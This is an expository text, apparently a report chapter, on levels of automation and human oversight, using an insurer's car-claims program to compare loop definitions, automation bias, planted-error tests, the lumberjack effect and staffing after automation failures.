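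Endsley and Kaber's numbered list contains a conflict of this kind. From level 6 to level 7, the computer takes over generating options entirely but no longer helps select them. Level 7 is therefore more automated than level 6 at the earlier stage but less automated at the later one, so the numbering reflects a judgment that the postulates do not support.

The second postulate is a convention. It suits many comparisons, because automation of a late stage usually comes with automation of the earlier ones and errors at a late stage leave less time for correction. But it ranks the filter that hid the email below a program that fills in payment forms, even though the filter could do more damage. An insurer that uses the degree of automation to decide which programs to examine first may therefore start with the wrong ones.

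### Steps that organization theorists include

Economists and management theorists had also divided decisions into steps, but to work out who in an organization should take each one. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) asked how organizations survive when the people who make decisions do not bear most of the financial results. They distinguished four steps. Initiation is drawing up proposals for resource use and contracts, ratification is choosing which proposals to carry out, implementation is carrying them out, and monitoring is measuring how well the decision-makers perform and rewarding them accordingly.

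| Work on the car door claim | Four-function model (2000) | Ten-level taxonomy (1999) | Economists' steps (1983) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide how generous the insurer should be | None | None | A separate decision with its own four steps |
| Collect the bill, photograph and policy | Information acquisition | Monitoring | Initiation |
| Work out whether the policy covers the dent | Information analysis | No separate step | Initiation |
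| Draw up the possible payments | No separate step | Generating | Initiation |
| Settle on $900 | Decision selection | Selecting | Initiation, if somebody else must approve it |
| Give permission to pay | Only as approval of the machine's suggestion | None | Ratification |
| Send the money | Action implementation | Implementing | Implementation |
| Check later whether $900 was right | None | None | Monitoring |

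The word "monitoring" appears in two columns with different meanings. The engineers use it for the first step, watching the process, while the economists use it for the last, judging whoever made the decision. A department can watch its process closely, with every claim visible on a dashboard, without ever judging whoever makes the decisions.

Fama and Jensen grouped initiation with implementation as decision management, and ratification with monitoring as decision control. They hypothesized that organizations run by people who do not bear the results separate management from control, so that nobody has exclusive rights to both over the same decision. Their cases included mutual insurance companies, whose policyholders bear the financial results but mostly take no part in running the business. Auditors apply the same idea when they recommend that an employee who sends out bills should not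 also receive or record customers' payments.

By this test, a more automated design can be better controlled than a less automated one. At present, the insurer's program proposes $900, and one handler both approves the amount and releases the money. With one-click payment, the program proposes and pays, the handler approves, and a manager checks the results, which is close to the separation that Fama and Jensen described. If the insurer then moved the decision to level 7, the program would propose, approve and pay, and people would only monitor the results.

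The argument needs some adjustment for software. Fama and Jensen wanted separation because people have their own interests. A program gains nothing from overpaying a garage, but the employee who maintains its rules might, and so might a garage owner who has worked out which bills get approved. Fama and Jensen also counted on a safeguard that takes less effort, the knowledge that colleagues pick up about one another while working together. Twenty-eight handlers in one office would probably notice if one of them never asked for a photograph, but no one works alongside the program that replaces their document work.

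The management scholar Henry Mintzberg drew on T. T. Paterson's work to trace a decision from information through to authorization and execution. He treated authorization as a separate step, which the engineering model lacks. The ten levels cover whether the operator must approve the machine's suggestions, but not whether the operator needs anyone's permission. If a handler settles a $12,000 claim entirely by hand, all four stages count as manual whether or not her manager must countersign it.

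Zheng and colleagues deal with this by describing authority separately from the work. For each activity, they list who performs it and who may approve, redirect, stop or escalate it. A participant may hold only some of these rights. For example, an AI system acting as critic may find a fault in an experiment but have no power to halt it. They add that approval is meaningful only if the person approving can inspect the evidence, request further checks and overrule the recommendation. At the insurer, a handler with the right to approve should therefore also have the right to see the whole file.

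The four stages end when the insurer pays the claim. Someone still has to audit whether the amount was right, and the evidence should come from outside the program. If the program that recommended $900 also writes the only record of why, the insurer has repeated the mistake of letting one clerk bill customers and record their payments. A repair estimate from a second garage or a call to the policyholder would provide independent evidence. Fama and Jensen's monitoring also includes rewards, but these have no effect on a program, so the insurer has to act on a bad result by changing the rules or withdrawing the program's authority.

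Dividing a function into steps creates the further task of coordinating them, which a profile of automation levels leaves out. Mintzberg, in *The Structuring of Organizations* (1979), defines structure as the ways in which an organization divides its labor into tasks and then coordinates them. A claims handler who does every step herself coordinates them in her head, and if page two of the policy is missing, she asks for it. When one program collects documents and another checks coverage, the second may treat the missing page as missing coverage. One remedy, drawn from Mintzberg's account of routine work, is to set standards beforehand for what each step passes to the next. The insurer could require the coverage program to return an incomplete file instead of giving a finding.

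*Setting goals.* Endsley and Kaber defined generating as drawing up options to achieve the system's goals, and in their experiment rewards and penalties fixed those goals for the students. In a firm, people argue about goals and change them. Suppose the insurer's managers decide to reduce payments by 2 percent and adjust the program to match. The recommended payment for the car door falls from $900 to $882, and the recommendations on the day's other claims also fall by 2 percent. The profile is still high for information and analysis, level 4 for decision and manual for action.

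## Saying whether people are in, on or out of the loop

The managers who lowered payments by 2 percent changed the result of 500 claims a day without opening a file. Most firms would still say that this department has "humans in the loop", meaning the handlers. "In the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are common shorthand for a person's part in an automated decision. They are easier to remember than ten levels, but different groups give them different meanings.

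### From feedback to permission

In control engineering, the loop is the feedback loop that the computer closes under supervisory control. A driver who sees her car drift and steers it back is in such a loop. By this standard, a handler who approves $900 for the car door and never learns whether the amount was right isn't in a loop, because she gets no feedback. Later usage kept the idea that a person gives permission but mostly dropped the idea that she gets feedback.

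Much of the change happened in the American military. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions. Staffing was one motive. An Air Force colonel told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the service could not keep having people physically fly its Predator and Reaper drones, and wanted one pilot in charge of a fleet of small, largely autonomous aircraft. People would still decide on airstrikes, so the same officer could be in the loop for those decisions while being on the loop for flying.

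Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report written with a Harvard Law School clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gave the three phrases definitions:

- in the loop: the robot selects targets and fires only on a human command
- on the loop: the robot does both under an operator who can override it
- out of the loop: the robot does both without any human input

Human Rights Watch also classed a weapon as fully autonomous if an operator was on the loop but supervised it too little to matter. Its example of doubtful supervision was an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets. According to the robotic warfare expert Peter Singer, the system's operator had half a second to veto a shot. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on such weapons drew the boundary differently, and its term "autonomous weapon system" included weapons that a human supervised, as Human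 Rights Watch (2013) noted in a review of the directive.

Companies adopted the phrase "on the loop" and gave it a more favorable meaning. *What Is Human-on-the-Loop (HOTL)?*, a page by the software vendor JumpCloud, recommends the arrangement because it avoids the bottlenecks caused by having a person approve every action.

The ethics guidelines that the European Commission published in 2019 added a third set of meanings, for human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The law firm Kramer Levin quotes their definition of in the loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". On the loop means taking part in the system's design and then monitoring it in operation. datacraft's *Human oversight* paraphrases in command as overseeing the system as a whole and deciding when and how to use it.

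### Gates, switches and the ten levels

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers the clearest way to connect the phrases to the ten levels. Its test is what happens if the person does nothing, as in the earlier example of the handler who goes home at noon. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them. The division between the two again falls between levels 5 and 6.

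Other definitions divide these categories differently. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) defines a person as in the loop if they can start or stop the automation, and on the loop if they control only its planning. The table applies four definitions to the insurer's payments.

| Definition | Level 5: payment waits for approval | Level 6: two hours to veto | Level 7: notice after payment | Person only sets the rules |
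|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | In | On, or effectively out if the time is too short | On if she can still override, otherwise out | Out |
| Baum and Laux | In | On | On if she reviews results and corrects the program | On |
| EU guidelines of 2019 | In | In, if read literally | On | On |
| Cowen and Williams | In | In | In if she can stop the program | On |

The four definitions agree only about level 5. At level 7, the handler can be classified in two ways even under a single definition. She cannot stop the $900 before it leaves, which suggests she is out of the loop, but a refund agreement with the garage would let her get the money back, which suggests she is on it. At level 8, she learns of a payment only by asking, so her position depends on whether anyone ever asks. Some military writers add a fourth phrase, "over the loop", for such arrangements. *Principles into Practice*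 uses it for a person who has strategic oversight but little detailed control, and who may lack the information to intervene well.

Baum and Laux divide "on the loop" oversight into three kinds by timing. Synchronous oversight can still change the decision in question. Asynchronous oversight, such as a weekly audit, changes only later decisions. Anticipatory oversight sets limits before the system runs. Almost any manager who writes a rule might count as providing anticipatory oversight, so Baum and Laux also require that the manager can inspect the results and revise the rule while the system is in use. Even so, an insurer could say it has "humans on the loop" when nobody looked at a particular claim, and the policyholder would be unlikely to realize this.

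In its own records, the insurer would do better to note whether each decision takes effect if nobody acts and how long somebody has to undo it.

The gate test also doesn't measure whether the person thinks about the case. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as being in the loop "however routine", so the handler who approves 60 unopened claims with one click is in the loop, although the effective level, judging by her records, is about 6. The test also doesn't show whether she judges the claim independently, which Baum and Laux treat as a separate dimension. They contrast people who form their own view with people whose judgment depends on how the machine presents the case. A handler who reads only the documents that the program selected is closer to the second group.

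### Which loop

Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car shows that a person's place in, on or out of the loop depends on which process one considers. The car may need a person's confirmation to change lanes, which puts her in that loop. It may choose its own route unless she overrides it, which puts her on that loop. It may also brake in an emergency too fast for her to intervene, so she can influence the braking only by adjusting the settings beforehand.

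An organization has at least four loops of this sort. Suppose the insurer lets its program pay claims under $1,000 at level 8, and 300 of the day's 500 claims are under that amount.

| Loop | What somebody settles | Arrangement at the insurer | People's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single case | Whether to pay $900 for this door | The program pays, and nobody looks | Out |
| Batch or queue | Whether the day's payments continue, and which claims go to handlers | A team leader watches the daily total and can suspend payments | On |
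| Rule or model | Which claims the program may pay, and how it calculates the amount | No change takes effect until a manager signs it | In |
| Goal | How generous to be, and whether to use the program at all | The directors decide | In |

The manager is out of the first loop and in the third. If she signs new rules once a month, each signature covers about 6,250 claims (300 × 250 ÷ 12). A rule that overpays each claim by $10 costs the insurer $62,500 before the next signature, whereas a handler who misses one such error costs it $10. An hour spent testing a rule is therefore likely to save more than an hour spent approving small claims. But the manager cannot see details that a handler sees, such as an email in which the policyholder mentions an older dent.

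The reverse arrangement is easy to overlook. A handler might approve every payment while the software's supplier updates the model overnight without asking the insurer. She is in the first loop, but nobody at the insurer is in the third. Baum and Laux describe the customer's cycle of setting up, using and inspecting a system as nested inside the longer period in which the supplier maintains it. A contract that gives the insurer the right to test and refuse updates would put somebody back in the third loop.

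One person can also hold several positions. The manager who signs the rules may also review the results, in which case she inspects her own work. Baum and Laux regard such double roles as a design problem. The insurer's simplest remedy is to have another manager review the results, for the same reasons Fama and Jensen gave for separating management from control.

### What Article 14 asks

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain safety components of products and uses in fields such as education and asylum. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers, which the Act calls providers, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It does not use the loop phrases. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider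 may build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organization that uses it.

The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
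- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

A properly equipped supervisor on the loop could satisfy the list without approving each decision, and Baum and Laux interpret statutory oversight in this way. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A separate data protection law limits decisions made solely by machines.

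These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them until December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and until August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Its stated reasons include delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030. Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not settling car repair claims, so the claims department could probably treat Article 14 as a model rather than a legal requirement.

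The AI Act's approach to automation bias is incomplete. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the provider has the duty to enable awareness of the bias, while the bias arises in the deployer's organization and has organizational as well as technical causes. The company that sells the claims program can put a warning on the screen, but it cannot change how many claims the insurer expects a handler to finish in a day. Article 26 of the Act does require deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, but people who know about a bias can still be affected by it.

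### Whether approval catches errors

Automation bias is much older than current AI. Laux and Ruschemeier cite research on it in aviation, medicine, the military, hiring, national security and public administration. Singer saw it in the operators of the rocket-defense guns, few of whom were willing to challenge the machine's judgment, which they took to be better than their own.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argued that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms, while the evidence suggests that they cannot do what the policies ask of them. As a result, Green argued, the policies make faulty systems look safe. He proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit the case for democratic review. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's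 *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complained that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

Approval can still be useful despite the critique. The careless approvers in the earlier comparison caught only 10 percent of the wrong recommendations, but that still corrected 200 wrong payments in a month. Approval does harm when the insurer expects it to catch 80 percent and drops other checks as a result. Green's demand for evidence applies well to a firm, where whoever proposes an approval step should have to show how many errors it catches.

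Regulators have begun to ask for something similar. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced a guide for companies that use AI agents. IMDA, the government agency that developed the guide, wants human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether the oversight remains effective. Such audits are difficult because, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain, proving automation bias requires a known right answer, which many decisions lack.

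### The planted-error test

An organization can get around this obstacle with a planted-error test, in which it gives its approvers recommendations it knows are wrong and counts how many they catch.

The insurer could run the test as follows:

1. Take 100 closed claims on which two experienced handlers agreed, and replace the names and dates.
2. Introduce one error into each recommendation, such as a wrong amount or a missed exclusion in the policy.
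3. Mix five of them into each day's 500 claims for 20 working days, with nothing to mark them out.
4. Block the payments, so that no money leaves if a handler approves one.
5. Count the share that handlers change, refuse or question.

If handlers catch 62 of the 100 planted claims, the true catch rate is probably between about 52 and 72 percent, given the sample size. Combined with the override rate, this gives an estimate of how many wrong recommendations got through. If handlers changed 2 percent of 10,000 genuine recommendations, or 200, and these were 62 percent of the wrong ones, then about 323 were wrong and 123 got through. Across the likely range of catch rates, between about 80 and 185 got through. Checking all 100 planted claims fully would take 33 hours and cost about $1,700.

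The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, which may not be true. Copying errors found in past audits is safer than inventing new ones. It also helps to plant both errors that are visible in the file as the handler sees it and errors that are visible only in documents the program filtered out. If handlers catch 80 percent of the first kind and 5 percent of the second, more careful reading won't help them much, because they need the missing documents.

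The test gives little information about individual handlers, because 100 errors spread over 28 handlers come to fewer than four each. Giving every handler 100 would take 2,800 planted errors, or 560 working days at five a day. The insurer should tell staff that it runs such tests, without saying when, and report the results for the whole department. Handlers who expect punishment for a missed error may protect themselves by questioning sound recommendations.

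### What an approver needs

A low catch rate has several possible causes, and most of them are outside the approver's control. Baum and Laux observe that the right causal position is not enough without capacity, information and authority. In a claims department, an approver needs five things:

- *Time.* With six productive hours, a handler who approves 56 claims a day has about six and a half minutes for each. At 180 a day she has two, although checking coverage by hand takes six.
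- *Information.* She needs the reasons for the recommendation as well as the unfiltered file.
- *Competence.* She must be able to settle the claim without the program, or she has nothing to compare its figure with.
- *Authority.* Her refusal has to stop the payment. If it only adds a comment to the file, she is not a gate.
- *No penalty for refusing.* Suppose the insurer expects 60 claims a day, which allows six minutes each. If a refusal means settling the claim by hand, it takes 20 minutes, and she falls more than two claims behind.

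The last of these is the easiest to miss, because a penalty can exist without anyone intending it. A manager who wants honest refusals could leave refused claims out of the daily target.

### Approval as a way of fixing responsibility

Defenders of approval reply to this evidence that a signature establishes who is accountable for a decision, even if the signer catches few errors. Human Rights Watch raised a related concern when it objected that no one, whether commander, programmer, manufacturer or robot, could satisfactorily be held accountable for an unlawful killing by a fully autonomous weapon. Baum and Laux also accept that a watcher who deliberately lets a decision stand certifies it, although she has no causal effect on it. In the insurer's case, a named approver gives a policyholder someone to question and an auditor a place to start.

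The reply works best when the signer had a real chance to refuse. A handler given two minutes and half the documents had no such chance, and making her answer for the payment creates the mismatch between responsibility and control that Beller, Flemisch and colleagues warned about. It may also draw attention away from the manager who set the two-minute limit. If the insurer mainly wants somebody to answer for small payments, the manager who signs the payment rules is a better choice, since she can test a rule before signing it and change it afterwards. The insurer can still ask handlers to sign, but it should then record the signature as a means of accountability and assume that handlers catch no more errors than the planted-error test has found.

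## Choosing a level: routine gains against the cost of failure

A planted-error test measures an approval step that already exists. An insurer that has yet to decide whether handlers should approve payments, or only hear about them afterwards, must choose a level first. Parasuraman and colleagues included a procedure for this in their 2000 paper:

1. Pick the type of automation, meaning which of the four stages the machine will take on.
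2. Pick a level for each of those stages.
3. Test the choice against human performance: people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills.
4. Test it against the machine's reliability and the cost of its errors.
5. Change the types or levels and repeat until the design passes both tests.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what a system is doing now and what it will do next. Complacency is the habit of not checking a machine because it has usually been right.

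The order of the tests matters because a firm that starts from a vendor's accuracy figure skips to step 4. It can then approve a program that is right 98 percent of the time without asking who will handle the other 2 percent of cases, or who will do the work when the program stops.

Suppose the insurer first considers level 7 for payments, where the program pays and then notifies a handler. This sharply reduces workload, which counts in favor of level 7 at step 3. But handlers who only read notices lose track of what the program is doing and stop practicing the decisions they would have to make without it. The insurer therefore tries level 4, where the program suggests an amount and a handler decides. At step 4, the insurer finds that an error on a car door costs a few hundred dollars, which the garage will usually refund, while an error on a $12,000 claim may end in a lawsuit. On the next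 round, it might put small claims at level 7 and keep large ones at level 4.

Parasuraman and colleagues accepted high automation of gathering and analyzing information, provided that it was reliable. They were more cautious about automating decisions, and considered a high level doubtful wherever the design relies on people to take over when the machine fails. This objection is weaker where nobody could act in time anyway, as with emergency braking in a car. Most insurance claims can wait a day, so the objection applies if the insurer's emergency plan is to revert to manual processing.

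The insurer has to weigh lost skill against saved labor, but the procedure's five steps include no formula for comparing them.

### The lumberjack effect

The lumberjack effect is the idea that more automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, attributes the greater harm to three problems. People don't notice that something is wrong because they have stopped checking. They don't understand what is wrong, partly because they remember their own choices better than a machine's and partly because many machines don't show how they reached theirs. They have also lost the skill to do the work themselves. The automation's first failure is the worst because nobody expects it.

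A claims handler could suffer all three. After a year of sound recommendations from a program, she no longer opens the files, so she doesn't notice when it stops applying a flood exclusion in March. When somebody points out the error, she can't say which claims it affected, and by then she hasn't read a flood policy for months.

Wickens describes an experiment in which people steered a simulated robot arm past obstacles, using three camera views. They worked by hand, with an orange line on the screen that showed the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After practice, they completed six trials with perfect automation. On the seventh, the experimenters disabled the proximity warning and entered wrong coordinates, so that the line led into a table. The autopilot had produced the best speed and accuracy until then, but its users did worst when it failed. The line alone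 had also improved routine performance, and it did little to worsen performance in the failure. In terms of the four stages, the line helped with analysis, while the autopilot also took over decision and action.

Wickens thinks better displays can help people cope when a highly automated aid fails. In a second experiment, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of sound advice, it recommended a maneuver that would bring one aircraft into conflict with another. Half the participants had an extra display showing altitudes, and they handled this first failure much better. For a claims handler, the nearest equivalent is having the original documents open beside the recommendation. The experiment did not test the failure of a less automated aid, so it does not show whether a good display removes the disadvantage of a high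 level of automation or only reduces it.

Adding a second aid can also do harm. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports a simulation of air traffic control in which people had a simple aid that highlighted aircraft and a more automated one. The combination could help when only the more automated aid failed. When the highlighting failed too, people detected fewer failures, apparently because they had relied on it to direct their attention. At the insurer, a program that highlights documents and one that recommends payments may both depend on the same scanned file, so one bad scan could make both fail.

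### What 18 experiments found

The main evidence for the effect is a 2014 meta-analysis by Wickens, Linda Onnasch and two colleagues. It pools the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the designs by degree of automation and again by how well people performed with them, assigning tied ranks where a difference was not statistically significant. They then measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

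| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, while the automation works | 16 | 0.509 |
| Return-to-manual performance, after it breaks down | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 |

More automation usually went with better routine performance but, less consistently, with worse performance once people had to resume the work by hand. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, was unaffected in four and rose in two.

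Tau measures how consistently results point in one direction, not how large they are. An average of −0.337 could come from small or large losses, so the insurer cannot convert it into a dollar amount or a number of unpaid claims.

Onnasch and the others concluded that harm was most likely once automation moved from analysis to selecting actions, which is the finding most relevant to choosing a level. In the six experiments where the designs differed in whether the machine only supplied information or also helped to select the action, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. Where return-to-manual performance matters, they recommended keeping people involved, at least to some extent, in deciding and acting. They also doubted the popular advice that a medium level is best, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

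The figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and both came from the same group in Berlin. The seven other experiments that measured it averaged about −0.17.

If the boundary is real, level 4 is already on the wrong side of it, because the program suggests the amount. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that systems meant to support a decision often automate it unintentionally and turn the person into a passive supervisor. The insurer could remedy this at little cost by having the program hide its figure until the handler has entered her own, since its staffing for level 4 still allows the four minutes it takes to settle an amount by hand.

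### The control-room challenge

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning examined the other four separately. One found better routine performance with more automation, one found worse and two found no difference. None of those that measured return-to-manual performance or situation awareness found an effect on either. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the meta-analysis might predict performance on simple tasks that students learn in a few hours, but saw little use in it for designers of complex workplaces.

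*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews worked through test procedures for a pressure relief system, by hand and with three degrees of help from a computerized procedure system. During the tests, a valve failed to close. The crews' handling of the fault did not differ significantly between the degrees of automation, and their measured situation awareness was better with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

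Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system kept working, so the crews never had to cope with a failure of the automation under study.
- The test of situation awareness asked which readings were important, and a well-trained operator may know that without knowing what the readings currently are.
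- The operators themselves reported more trouble with being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show whether a trade-off existed.

They praised the attempt to test experts in realistic conditions and left open whether the effect applies to real workplaces.

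The first objection matters most to an insurer because it separates two kinds of emergency. In the first, a hailstorm brings in thousands of unusual claims while the program keeps running. This resembles the stuck valve, and the nuclear study gives some reason to think that experts can handle it as well with more automation as with less. In the second, the program itself goes down, and the study did not include an event of that kind.

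*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) argues that definitions of failure can be too narrow or too broad to explain how people respond. It reviews three aviation safety events that did not fit the narrow definition. In some such cases, a sensor feeds false data to a machine that then does exactly what its designers intended. At the insurer, a supplier's price list might have a misplaced decimal point. The claims program would then add up the bill correctly and recommend a payment ten times too high.

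The paper drew fifteen commentaries, which did not settle the dispute. Some of the other evidence against the effect is limited because one of the experiments with military personnel had six participants and another had three for each level of automation. In the nuclear study, every scenario contained a valve fault, so the crews probably expected one after the first. There is also evidence for the effect among experienced people in complex settings. Gawron listed 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, and about 58 percent involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. But a list of accidents leaves out flights on which pilots took over successfully, so it cannot show how often high automation leads to a bad recovery.

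### Skills that people stop using

An experiment lasting a few hours can show people losing track of what a machine is doing, but not slowly losing a skill. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. None measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Only two had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

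Better evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

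The centers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so a change in patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, it counts against the idea that harm begins when machines select actions, because the software only highlighted parts of the image and the doctors made every decision.

People may not notice their own decline. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports on a Macquarie University study in which drivers using automation recognized hazards more slowly than active drivers, yet overestimated their own awareness and readiness to respond. Those drivers had lost attention rather than skill, but the insurer's handlers could misjudge themselves in the same way. The insurer would learn more by giving handlers a few claims without the program and timing the work than by asking them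 whether they could still settle a claim by hand.

### When the operator is a department

In the experiments, the person who resumed the work after a failure had been at the machine throughout. A department may have nobody to resume it, because the staff left when it adopted the program. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, proposes looking at how a whole system of people and machines responds to a failure, which for the insurer starts with counting the remaining staff.

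At level 4, a handler spends eight minutes on each claim: four settling the amount, two paying it and two checking what the program found. The day's claims take 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours, which requires 12 handlers. Level 7 requires five, who deal with the claims the program cannot finish. If the program stops completely, each handler goes back to spending 20 minutes on a claim and can settle 18 a day.

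| | By hand | Level 4 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers | 28 | 12 | 5 |
| Staff cost per year | $2,100,000 | $900,000 | $375,000 |
| Claims settled per day in a total failure | 500 | 216 | 90 |
| Share of the day's 500 claims | 100 percent | 43 percent | 18 percent |
| Unsettled claims after ten working days | 0 | 2,840 | 4,100 |

These figures assume that the remaining handlers work as fast as before. If lack of practice raised the time per claim to 30 minutes, the five handlers at level 7 would settle 60 claims a day, or 12 percent. The department would then have lost 6 percentage points of its capacity to reduced skill and 82 to departures.

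The dispute over the lumberjack effect therefore matters less to a department than to a control room. Jamieson and Skraaning may be right that experts respond to trouble equally well at every level of automation, but five experts who made no mistakes would still cover only 18 percent of the claims. In the laboratory experiments, the number of people stayed the same when the level changed, whereas a firm usually automates to reduce staff.

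Hiring during an outage is slow, and the only people who could train the recruits are the handlers already working through the backlog. Some of the department's knowledge, such as which garages tend to inflate their bills, will also have left with the staff.

### What a failure may cost

Level 7 saves the insurer $525,000 a year compared with level 4, the pay of seven handlers. Against this stands the extra loss, meaning what a failure costs at level 7 minus what the same failure would have cost at level 4. Level 7 is worth choosing if:

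annual saving > failures per year × extra loss per failure

If a failure happens once every five years, or 0.2 times a year, the extra loss per failure must stay below $525,000 ÷ 0.2, which is about $2.6 million. If one happens every two years, the limit falls to $1.05 million. This calculation leaves out the cost of everyday errors, which also differs between the two levels.

A short outage probably stays within the limit. On each day of an outage, the department settles 126 fewer claims at level 7 than it would at level 4, so a ten-day outage leaves 1,260 more claims waiting. Level 4 would be the better choice only if each of these claims cost the insurer more than $2,080 in complaints, rental cars and lost customers. That is a lot for a dented car door, but perhaps not for a house that has burned down. After a 60-day outage, the extra backlog would be 7,560 claims, and level 4 would be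 the better choice if each cost more than about $350.

Unnoticed errors can reach the limit sooner. Suppose a faulty price list adds $200 to every payment, which costs $100,000 a day. After 26 days, the wrong payments would use up five years of savings. Suppose also that handlers at level 4 would spot the error and have it corrected after two days, while at level 7 it would last until an audit 30 working days after it began. The extra loss at level 7 would be $2.8 million before any refunds, which is more than the five years of savings. The insurer could reduce that loss considerably by auditing a sample of payments every week.

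The failure rate is the least certain number in the calculation. A program that fails 0.6 times a year on average still has about a 5 percent chance (e^−3) of running for five years without a failure, so a five-year record with no failures does not establish that they are rare. At that rate, the limit on the extra loss is only $875,000. A new program has no record, and a major update can make an old record irrelevant.

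The insurer could also keep level 7 and pay for some protection. At $50,000 a year, a contract with an outside claims firm to keep trained handlers on call would be worthwhile if it reduced the loss per failure by more than $250,000, again assuming one failure in five years. Before signing, the insurer should ask which other companies have the same arrangement. If several of them use the same claims program, an outage at its vendor would leave them all needing the same handlers at once.

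## Supervising by exception: queues, staffing and missed errors

The five handlers the insurer keeps at level 7 work on exceptions, the claims that the program passes to a person. The other claims go out without anyone looking at them. The insurer can work out in advance whether five people are enough, but finding out whether the right claims reach them is harder.

### From Taylor's reports to knowledge hierarchies

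Managers supervised by exception long before they had computers. In *Shop Management*, first published in 1903, the American engineer Frederick Taylor recommended the exception principle, under which a manager receives only condensed reports that compare results with past averages or standards. An assistant reads these reports first and points out the exceptions, "both the especially good and especially bad". This frees the manager to consider policy and study the character and fitness of his most important subordinates. Taylor contrasted this approach with that of a manager who has a mass of detail pass over his desk and feels that this keeps him in touch with the business.

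Exception queues usually lack two features of this arrangement. First, Taylor's assistant reviewed reports on the whole business, including work that had apparently gone well. A claims program usually selects its own exceptions, so nobody sees a mistake that it rates as safe. Second, Taylor also wanted to hear about unusually good results. A week with almost no flagged claims would count as an exception for him, but a list of flagged claims cannot show it.

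Jay Galbraith's *Organization Design: An Information Processing View* (1974) explains why exceptions pile up. The more uncertain the work, the more information an organization has to process while doing it. Rules cover the situations people foresaw, and managers decide the rest. This works until there are too many exceptions for the managers to handle. The organization can then reduce the need for information, by allowing slack such as longer deadlines or by giving each unit everything it needs to finish its own work. Or it can process more information, through better information systems or direct contact between departments. Galbraith warned that an organization that chooses none of these gets slack anyway, as late or poor work, which at the insurer would mean longer waits for policyholders.

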